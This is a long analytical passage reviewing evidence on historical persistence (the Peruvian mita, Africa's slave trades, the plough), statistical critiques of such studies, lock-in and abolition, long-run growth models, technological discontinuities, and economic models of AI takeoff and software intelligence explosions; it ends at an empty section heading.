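In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) used regression discontinuity, which relies on the assumption that everything else that matters changes gradually across the boundary. If that holds, a sudden jump in living standards at the boundary must come from the mita, which applied on only one side. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where climate and population also change abruptly, so Dell used only a stretch that cuts across the mountains. Within 100 km of that stretch, the average elevation is 4,042 metres on the mita side and 4,018 on the other. Just before the mita began, Spanish inspectors assessed how much tax each district could afford to pay, and the amounts were about the same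 on both sides.

Living standards today are not the same. Dell estimated that the mita lowers household consumption by around 25 per cent and raises the share of children with stunted growth by around 6 percentage points. The consumption figures come from a survey of 1,478 households in 2001, and the heights from a 2005 census of schoolchildren that covers 158,848 children aged six to nine. She tried three ways of allowing for gradual geographical differences:

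| How Dell allowed for location | Household consumption in mita districts | Stunted children, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 25% lower (not significant) | 7.0 more (not significant) |
| Distance to the Potosí silver mine | 29% lower | 8.0 more |
| Distance to the mita boundary | 24% lower | 7.3 more |

These estimates use districts within 100 km of the boundary and are similar in size, but the most flexible method's estimate for consumption is very imprecise, ranging from about 49 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher. The evidence on stunting is stronger. When Dell compared only districts that touch the boundary, even the latitude and longitude method gave a significant difference of 11.4 points.

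Her explanation is based on land ownership. Inside the mita area, Spain discouraged haciendas (large estates with their own labourers) because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, estate owners had secure titles and the political connections to get roads built. Peru broke up the estates in the 1970s, but the roads remain. Soon after the mita ended, the government abolished communal landownership in the mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles, and confiscations, rebellions and banditry followed.

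An official in 1573 could easily have foreseen that the mita would harm the men it conscripted, but he could hardly have foreseen that their descendants would be poorer partly because they had no large landowners nearby. Many economists even blame large landowners for Latin America's poverty. Such cases are therefore hard to use as a model for influencing the far future on purpose, because an effect can persist for centuries through a mechanism nobody could have planned.

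Chance also had a limited part in the mita. Officials chose districts by their elevation and distance from the mines, and included enough of them to fill a quota of workers. With a slightly different quota, the boundary would have been elsewhere, and different families would have been subject to the mita. But Spain had strong reasons to force somebody to work at Potosí, because it held the largest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire and epidemics had made workers scarce and expensive.

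### Slave trades and ploughs

Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, estimated how many people were taken from each African country. Between 1400 and 1900, slave traders took about 12 million people from Africa across the Atlantic, and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Shipping records show which ports people left from, but not where they were captured. Nunn therefore added documents that recorded people's ethnic origins, such as sales registers and notices about runaways, which covered 80,656 people in the Atlantic trade. If these documents listed four people from a coastal country for every one from the country inland of it, he assigned a fifth of the port's total to the inland country. He tested the method on three groups of people whose port and origin were both known, and it gave the right origin for 83 to 98 per cent of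 them.

Across 52 countries, those that lost more people to the slave trade relative to their size had lower incomes in 2000. Doubling the number of people taken is associated with 5 to 9 per cent lower income, depending on which other differences between countries Nunn allowed for. He calculated that, if the relationship is causal, reducing slave exports by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, would raise income per person from $1,249 to $1,864 in a country with the average income.

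Nunn found that the areas with the densest populations in 1400, which were probably the most prosperous, tended to lose the most people to the slave trades. This is evidence against the explanation that the countries that lost the most people were simply poorer to begin with. Portuguese traders wanted partners with markets and a central government, and found them in the Kongo kingdom, while violent resistance in Gabon kept the trade there small. Nunn also used the sailing distances from each country to the places that bought slaves, since these affected how many people traders took but had nothing to do with how rich a country already was. The relationship between losing more people and having lower incomes today remained. This method would mislead if distance from those markets affects modern incomes in some other way, such as through ordinary trade.

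Nunn thinks the damage lasted because the slave trades destroyed states and set neighbours against each other. People needed guns to protect themselves from raiders, and they could get guns by selling captives, so they raided others. In 1526 King Affonso of Kongo complained to Portugal that kidnappers were taking even his own relatives. If Nunn is right, the trades still had effects more than a century after they ended. But his study contains little evidence about chance, because the trades consisted of countless decisions over 500 years, and the sailing distances that helped determine who suffered most were fixed by geography.

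The third study concerns values, so it is closer to MacAskill's argument than the other two. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so in societies that used the plough, men worked the fields and women worked at home. Boserup thought that people came to see this division as natural and kept to it after they left farming. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* compares the traditional farming methods of people's ancestors with women's roles today, and finds that women whose ancestors used the plough are less likely to work outside the home. It finds a similar pattern among the children of immigrants, who share the same laws and economy but have inherited different customs. But whether a society adopted the plough depended heavily on its soil and crops,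 so this study is also better evidence of persistence than of chance.

### Neighbouring places resemble one another

All three studies compare places, and places near each other tend to be alike. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly (2019) argued that this makes many such results look much more certain than they are. Kelly asks the reader to picture a map where richer towns stand higher. Rich towns tend to have rich neighbours, so the map shows rolling hills instead of jagged peaks. A map of medieval heresy trials would also have rolling hills. Some hills on one map will line up with hills or valleys on the other, even if heresy and income are unrelated.

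To measure the problem, he simulated 200 places scattered over a square, gave each two unrelated characteristics that varied smoothly across the map, and tested whether one predicted the other. Researchers usually call such a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above about 2, which should happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. When the resemblance between places died out over a tenth of the square's width, about 20 per cent of the results were significant. When it extended over three tenths of the width, nearly half were, and a t-statistic had to reach 5.5 to be as rare by chance as 2 is supposed to be.

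Kelly then examined 27 studies from four leading economics journals, and only about a quarter of their results held up. *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly's later paper on 25 studies, found that simple allowances for geographical trends typically more than halved the effect.

The 2019 paper tested the simplest version of each result, without allowing for other differences between places, so the fuller versions might have done better. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested those fuller versions in 30 studies. They removed broad geographical patterns and then divided each map into a few large regions, usually four, so that neighbours would no longer count as independent evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level. The table gives Conley and Kelly's p-values for the three studies above. A p-value is the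 probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect.

| Study | Original method | With a simple geographical trend | With Conley and Kelly's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Slave trades and income | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Plough and women's roles | under 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

For the slave trades, Conley and Kelly think a less drastic correction is adequate, and it gives 0.09. Their test of the mita has 1,477 observations, so it concerns the household survey, not the much larger census of children's heights. Dell had already reported the survey's weakness. The plough result depends heavily on comparisons between continents. A country's latitude and world region alone account for 63 per cent of the variation in plough use.

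The new method rarely produces false positives, but it also makes real effects hard to detect. With four regions, a result needs a t-statistic of 3.2 to be significant. Conley and Kelly accept that history's effects could be enormous or trivial, and write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

Their results give some reason to think that the effects are not all noise. If none of the 30 effects were real, about half the p-values should be above 0.5, but only five are, and the median is 0.21. Selective publication could produce the same pattern, though, because journals prefer striking correlations, and a correlation that was striking by luck will usually still look fairly strong after a correction. The most reasonable conclusion is that some historical events probably have effects for centuries, but economists have been far too confident about which events do and how large the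 effects are.

### From centuries to millions of years

Even if all these results are correct, an effect that lasts for centuries could still eventually fade away. Suppose the mita's effect halves every 500 years. By 2001, 189 years after the mita ended, 77 per cent of the effect would have remained, and nobody could distinguish that from 100 per cent with data as imprecise as Dell's. After 10,000 years, about a millionth would remain. In Tarsney's model, this rate of decay corresponds to an r of about 0.0014 a year. That is ten times too high for his far-future grant to beat public health, even if humanity settles the stars.

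But if advanced AI arrives in 50 years, 93 per cent of an effect that began today would remain. The historical studies are therefore some evidence that today's institutions could shape the world in which advanced AI arrives, though they are almost no evidence that events before AI have permanent effects by themselves.

The studies also measure averages, whereas the future of civilisation is a single case. A difference in average income between two groups of districts doesn't show what happened in any one district, and in two thirds of the studies that Conley and Kelly examined, the effect in at least one large region was the opposite of the overall result. Researchers also tend to study events that seem to have had lasting effects, so even a perfect set of such studies wouldn't show how often the effects of events disappear.

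No past society has had institutions run by AI either. MacAskill claims in his essay for Forethought that the causes of past upheaval will end, and four centuries of Peruvian history cannot confirm or refute that. Estimates of economic growth go back much further, but they measure the size of whole economies, not the effects of particular events.

### Keyboards and market accidents

Economists' fiercest debate about the role of chance has been over the typewriter keyboard. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY became the standard through a series of accidents in the late nineteenth century. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. By the time August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster keyboard in 1936, it was too late to switch.

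W. Brian Arthur (1989) described the general mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, two kinds of customer arrive in random order. One kind prefers product A and the other prefers B, but everyone also benefits from owning what most other people own. At first they all buy their favourite. If A happens to get far enough ahead, every customer from then on buys A, including those who prefer B.

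If the two kinds of customer are equally common and the decisive lead is ten customers, the market takes 100 customers on average to settle. Each product starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning. The product that makes the first sale then has a 55 per cent chance, and a lead of five raises that to 75 per cent. Once the lead reaches ten, no single customer can affect the outcome. The leading product gets every new customer, whereas the share of red balls in the Pólya urn can settle at any value.

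In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the main example, the QWERTY keyboard. Much of the evidence for Dvorak's rival keyboard came from wartime US Navy trials, which they considered badly designed and in which Dvorak had probably been involved. A later trial for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a market is unlikely to stay stuck with a seriously inferior product, because someone could make money by helping people switch to a much better one.

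This criticism weakens the claim that the world got the wrong keyboard more than the claim that it could have got a different one. French typists still use AZERTY and German typists use QWERTZ, so similar countries have kept different standards for more than a century. Liebowitz and Margolis's general argument also applies less well to political values than to products. An employer can measure typing speed and profit from improving it, but people who live under bad values may have no agreed way to measure the loss, and those with the power to change the values may benefit from them.

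### Inventions that would have come anyway

Chance seems to matter much less for inventions themselves. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed many discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. They concluded that once a culture has the necessary knowledge and tools, someone will probably take the next step. The legal scholar Mark Lemley came to a similar view in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), after finding that most of the famous inventions he reviewed had several inventors working on nearly the same thing at nearly the same time.

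A list of this kind can't show how common independent discovery is, because it leaves out things that only one person discovered and things nobody has discovered yet. The inventors also weren't fully independent, since they had usually read the same earlier work. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to blindfolded people picking ripe apples. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, 368 will have one, and 368 will have none. So 42 per cent of the discoveries made would have more than one discoverer, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries had not been made.

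The next group can still pick the apples that everyone missed. After a second thousand people have tried, about 135 of the original apples remain, and after a fifth thousand, about seven. In this model, luck determines who makes a discovery and affects when, but hardly affects whether anyone does. If advanced AI is like this, the absence of one researcher or company would delay it a little at most. The model doesn't cover a decision by every company and government to stop looking, because it assumes that people keep reaching for apples.

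The typewriter, like Bell's telephone, would probably have been invented anyway, but several keyboard layouts would have worked. For lock-in, the important question is whether a society's values were more likely to emerge anyway, as the typewriter was, or were more a matter of chance, as its keyboard layout was.

### Was the abolition of slavery an accident?

Most large societies in history have allowed some form of slavery. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was far from inevitable. He gives much of the credit to a small number of Quakers and the British campaign that grew out of their work, and he considers it a serious possibility that without them, slavery might still be legal and widespread in a world with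 modern technology.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the best-known economic explanation of abolition, Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery when it stopped being profitable. In his account, the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline, and the new industrialists resented the trade privileges that protected them. He thought campaigners helped but economic change was the main cause. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Parliament later paid slave owners a sum equal to a large part of a year's government spending, which is hard to explain if it was only abandoning a failing business.

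The mita fits the economic account better. Spain introduced it when workers became scarce and, as Dell notes, abolished it when the silver had run out. But the liberal parliament in Cádiz that ended it also had its own objections to forced labour.

Independent repetition would be the best evidence that abolition was bound to happen, as it is for inventions. Several places did abolish slavery. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and won their freedom within a few years, without waiting for British campaigners. Some northern American states had already begun to end slavery. But people and ideas moved around the Atlantic, and Britain later used treaties and its navy to press other countries to stop trading in slaves. Counting each country as a separate case would repeat the mistake that Kelly found in the persistence studies. There may have been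 only two or three independent abolitions, too few to show that abolition would also have happened if history had gone differently.

MacAskill's view is plausible as an account of when and how abolition happened. Without the British campaign, slavery could well have lasted several decades longer in much of the world. The stronger claim that slavery might have lasted indefinitely is harder to defend, because enslaved people would have kept resisting and other campaigns might have started later.

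Abolition did not immediately become permanent either. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in mines, factories and camps. Both were industrial economies, which counts against the idea that industry makes forced labour obsolete. Both also did this after Europe had outlawed slavery, so a moral change that most people regarded as settled could still be undone.

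## Growth statistics and precedents for an abrupt break

The third step of the argument is that advanced AI may arrive abruptly. One way to judge this is to check how often the world economy, or a single technology, has suddenly departed from its past trend. Estimates of world output go back two million years. Some researchers see a few long phases of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, while others see a single process that has been speeding up throughout.

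### Growth in phases

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world output as a series of exponential phases, in each of which the economy takes a fixed time to double. The version he prefers has three:

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC, where the data begin |
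| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If a fourth phase brought a similar jump, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In the revised paper, Hanson (2000) wrote of a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson's odd-looking date of 2020 for an industrial revolution comes from the way he joins the phases. Farming took over abruptly because it competed with hunting for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, which made the second transition so gradual that growth had not yet reached the full industrial rate when he wrote.

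Data collected since Hanson made his fits show that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but his preferred fit implies growth by a factor of about 2.7. A simpler version, in which output doubles every 15 years in the last phase, implies a factor of about 2.4. The simpler version was much more accurate for the twentieth century. When Hanson fitted it only to data up to 1900, it implied 35-fold growth over the century, and the true figure was 37.

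The pattern is a poor guide to when the next growth phase will begin. If the industrial phase brought as much growth as each earlier phase did, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth in a slightly different way moves the dates to 2067 or 2075. Hanson had data on only three past accelerations, and one of them was the step from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of early humans.

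### Growth that speeds up with size

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model in which more people produce more ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so better techniques spread and feed more people, who produce still more ideas. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended this approach from population to economic output.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a simple example of accelerating growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles everything. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which triples every input and raises output ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold.

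The equation behind this is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05. Kremer's estimate, for population up to 1960, was 1.22.

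Any B above zero sends output to infinity in a finite time. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long. With B at 0.55, that is 68 per cent. The world economy's last doubling took 19 years, so the next would take 13, the one after that 9, then 6, and so on. These shrinking intervals add up to only 41 years, although there are infinitely many of them, and output would become infinite in 2060. In general, if output starts at y₀, then after t years

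y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

and the expression in brackets reaches zero when t = y₀^(−B) / (sB). Roodman's full model adds random shocks and gives a median date of 2047. Its date is earlier because the long record implies that the economy should already be growing faster than it is.

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate some time before 2047. It leaves out the time people need to adopt new inventions and the limits on energy and materials. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding. The infinity therefore implies that the old pattern has to end, but not whether growth will level off, collapse, or first become enormous. The year 2047 is also not a forecast of when any of this will happen.

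In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, but the equation had fitted the past well. The population growth rate then peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### The slowdown since about 1960

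The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Hyperbolic growth*, listed how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling took more than 20 years by his figures. Doubling times shrink through most of the list, as Kremer and Roodman's equation requires, but they have not shrunk over the past half century.

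A likely reason for the slowdown is that people stopped turning extra wealth into extra children. This broke the loop in Kremer's model, because a richer world no longer had proportionately more people to think of ideas. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. Factories can build computers far faster than families can raise workers, so advanced AI might restore the loop. The slowdown is therefore compatible with a later acceleration, but we can't tell from growth statistics that predate AI whether it can replace people so completely.

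Roodman's own checks show that a smooth equation also fails to predict the Industrial Revolution. For each date, he fitted his model to the earlier data only and compared the actual figure with the model's predicted range. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of that range, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Every figure since 1990 has been at a low percentile. The economy sped up more suddenly than the model predicted, then grew more slowly than it predicted.

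### How much do the ancient figures show?

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the data are too poor to establish whether growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. Nobody measured world output in the year 1, or for many centuries afterwards. The economist Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, explains in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014) that he multiplied population estimates by incomes he derived mostly from the theory that people lived near subsistence. The population estimates are also weak. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) compares six sets of them and describes the method behind all six as "educated guess-work".

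Plausible errors in the early figures could change the apparent pattern of growth. In Christiano's list, world output doubled between the years 0 and 1000. If the figure for the year 0 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, output may have quadrupled over that period or not grown at all. More elaborate statistics can't correct such errors, and the agreement among Kremer, DeLong and Hanson is weak confirmation because they took many of their figures from the same few books.

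Garfinkel described other possible histories in the discussion of his post. Growth may have slowed within each era until some breakthrough let it surge. Or it may have varied irregularly for thousands of years below a rough upper limit, which he thought was the most likely alternative to steady acceleration. Historians have suggested many causes for the Industrial Revolution, including cheap coal, secure property rights and a scientific culture. If one of these was the real cause, the economy's size did not cause the take-off, and its present size is no reason to expect another.

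Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output (B = 1), whereas any B above zero leads to infinite output. He accepted that growth may speed up in episodes and that the last episode may already have happened. But he noted that a history of such episodes does not make a dramatic future less likely, since Hanson's growth phases also imply one.

Garfinkel's criticism seems right about the centuries before 1500, and it removes most of the support for any precise law of growth. Even so, doubling times fell from many centuries to about twenty years, so the growth rate has changed greatly at least once, and people living before that change had no reason to expect it.

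### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching break in recent American data. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet the economy as a whole did not grow any faster. He explains that people need things other than information, such as food, and that producing almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials. Growth will accelerate if computers can easily replace these other inputs, because computers will then take over more and more of production. Otherwise, the scarce inputs will hold the economy back however cheap computing becomes.

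The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers switch from one input to another as relative prices change. The dividing line is 1. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* quotes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the elasticity is 1.25, the labour force is constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year. In the simulation, economic growth keeps accelerating even though the pace of innovation never changes.

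Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined an abrupt break as economic growth above 20 per cent a year and derived six signs that should appear as it approaches.

| Sign | Present? | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear | |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | No | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | About 2100 |
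| Capital is growing faster than output | No | |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity is surging in other industries, where official figures might have hidden the gains from computers | No | |

He concluded that the singularity is not near, but his data end in about 2015, before the boom in generative AI. He got the two dates by assuming that capital's share of income would keep rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, its past pace, until it reached 80 per cent. In his theory the change speeds up over time, so this method tends to give dates that are too late.

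The tests also detect a gradual acceleration better than a sudden one. If AI adds little to the economy until it can do whole jobs without help, most of the signs will appear only shortly before the break. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that a slow acceleration had not begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence against an abrupt one later.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

World output combines thousands of technologies, so jumps in some of them can go unnoticed in the total. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 38 trends, including building height, explosive power and the speed of Atlantic crossings (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

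The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress. The researchers extended the past trend, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how much sooner the new record came than the trend would have reached it. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

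- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, and the second, in 1866
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris in the First World War
- nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
- a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, discovered in 1987

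Another five events caused robust jumps worth between 10 and 100 years.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, which reached 62.5 metres, the tallest structures had taken 7,000 years to go from 5 metres to 13. Continuing that growth to the pyramid's height would have taken about 43,000 more years on a linear trend, or about 11,500 on an exponential one. The choice matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a ship that was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve of the kind Roodman fitted to world output.

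Whether an advance looks like an abrupt break depends partly on what people measure. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than other explosives of the same weight, but not clearly cheaper for the same effect. Large jumps were several times more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in the other measures.

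About a third of the trends in the AI Impacts survey had at least one large, robust jump. That figure is too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts studied many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate review of 50 technologies, gives a rough estimate of 4 in 50 and suggests that even this might be too high. In the AI Impacts survey, the average trend had a one-in-1,000 chance of such a jump in a given year, or about 3 per cent over 30 years. Only two of the trends, in chess and image recognition, were about AI, and neither had a substantial jump.

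So abrupt jumps are uncommon but not extraordinary, and some happen when steady progress has no visible effect until another limit is overcome. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic speed record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Something similar could happen if AI systems improve steadily at parts of a job but employers can't use them in place of people until the systems can do all of it.

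### What "continuous" means

This is close to the point on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have transformed the economy. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

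Yudkowsky replies in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that AI's effects can be abrupt even if the technology improves smoothly. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it produced no useful power. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. Yudkowsky also thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep moderately capable AI from doubling the economy in four years. He expects output to stay close to its usual trend until an AI appears that is powerful enough to ignore those obstacles, after which he expects everyone to die.

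Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage. This is a good reason to expect useful intermediate systems, but a weaker reason to expect the whole economy to double because of them, since hospitals, courts and building sites may take longer than four years to change how they work. Yudkowsky's examples show that a jump in effects is possible, but not how likely it is for AI.

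Hanson also expects growth to spread through the whole economy, but his own illustration of a new growth phase would almost certainly fail Christiano's test. The new phase first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it makes the growth rate 6 per cent higher than it would have been. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Although every curve in the model is smooth, output would double within one year before it had doubled over any complete earlier four-year period.

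A transition can also pass the test and still be extremely fast. Suppose the world economy is growing at about its recent rate of 3.7 per cent a year when the growth rate begins to double every 13 months. The table shows the five years ending with the first one-year doubling of the economy, and compares them with a case in which the growth rate doubles every 12 months.

| | Growth rate doubles every 13 months | Growth rate doubles every 12 months |
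|---|---|---|
| Output growth in year 1 | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Year 2 | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| Year 3 | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| Year 4 | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Total growth in years 1 to 4 | 104% | 92% |
| Christiano's test | Slow | Fast |

The two cases would feel nearly identical to anyone living through them, but only the first counts as slow. In both, output roughly quadruples in five years, whereas the last fourfold increase took about forty. The first year would look like an unusually strong boom, and statisticians would probably need the second year's figures to be sure that something extraordinary was happening. Governments would then have about three years before the first one-year doubling ended.

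## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Because we can't tell from past growth what would happen if AI did the research, several economists have modelled an intelligence explosion. In their models, progress speeds up if the extra research that better AI software can do outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Yudkowsky had already put the problem in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asked how much extra intelligence an AI would gain by investing its intelligence in improving itself. Part of his evidence was human evolution, which kept producing more capable brains without needing vastly more time for each step. But natural selection doesn't use capable brains to design better ones, and nobody can calculate a rate of return on AI research from the fossil record. The newer models rely on data about software instead.

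### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers, and let R be the total research effort. The usual equation is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort makes progress about 52 per cent faster. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A makes further progress about 24 per cent slower for the same effort.

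Once AI does all the research and hardware is fixed, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). This is the equation Roodman fitted to world output, with λ − β in place of his B. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. With the two values swapped, each takes about 15 per cent longer. The table shows how much time has passed after a given number of doublings if the first takes one month.

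| Doublings | Improvement in software | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 month | 1 month |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 months | 6.7 months |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 5.8 months | 20 months |
| 20 | About a million times | 7.2 months | 8.4 years |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 7.7 months | Never |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would together take only 7.7 times as long as the first. Physical limits would stop the doublings before that time, because a fixed set of chips can perform only a limited number of operations per second and no program can make each operation infinitely useful.

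Even in the slowing case, software becomes 32 times better in under seven months, so the speed of the first doubling can matter as much as whether later ones get shorter. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months. They suggest that this might fall to a month or two once AI can do all the research. A company could then use the computers that trained the AI to run millions of copies of it, compared with perhaps hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI software today. They add that the jump in research labor might be smaller if the first such systems need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people.

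### How large are the returns to research?

Eth and Davidson combine the two exponents into a single number, r = λ/β. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Because people already do this research, economists can estimate r before AI takes over, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The research group Epoch AI has made such estimates for several kinds of software, which Eth and Davidson report:

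| Software | Epoch AI's central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |

For image recognition, the field closest to modern AI, estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4, and the range should be wider if the number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. Eth and Davidson also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise taking this result with "an especially large grain of salt".

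Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. They think r might be up to twice as high because some improvements, such as better training and better ways of running a trained model, multiply one another. It might double again because efficiency figures miss new abilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers had more computing power every year during the period these data cover, and they may have been finding easy improvements that each larger scale made possible. Those would run out with fixed hardware, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

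The final range includes 1, and the adjustments are larger than the differences between most of the measured fields. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for estimating returns to research, warns that the difficulties of doing so can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. The data therefore don't strongly favour acceleration, but they do show that we can't dismiss it by claiming that research always has sharply diminishing returns.

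Two cases with the same r can also differ in speed. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work in their illustrations, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling then takes 21 per cent less time than the last, and the whole series takes 4.8 times as long as the first doubling. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.5, but the whole series takes 7.7 times as long as the first doubling.

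### Do researchers need more computers?

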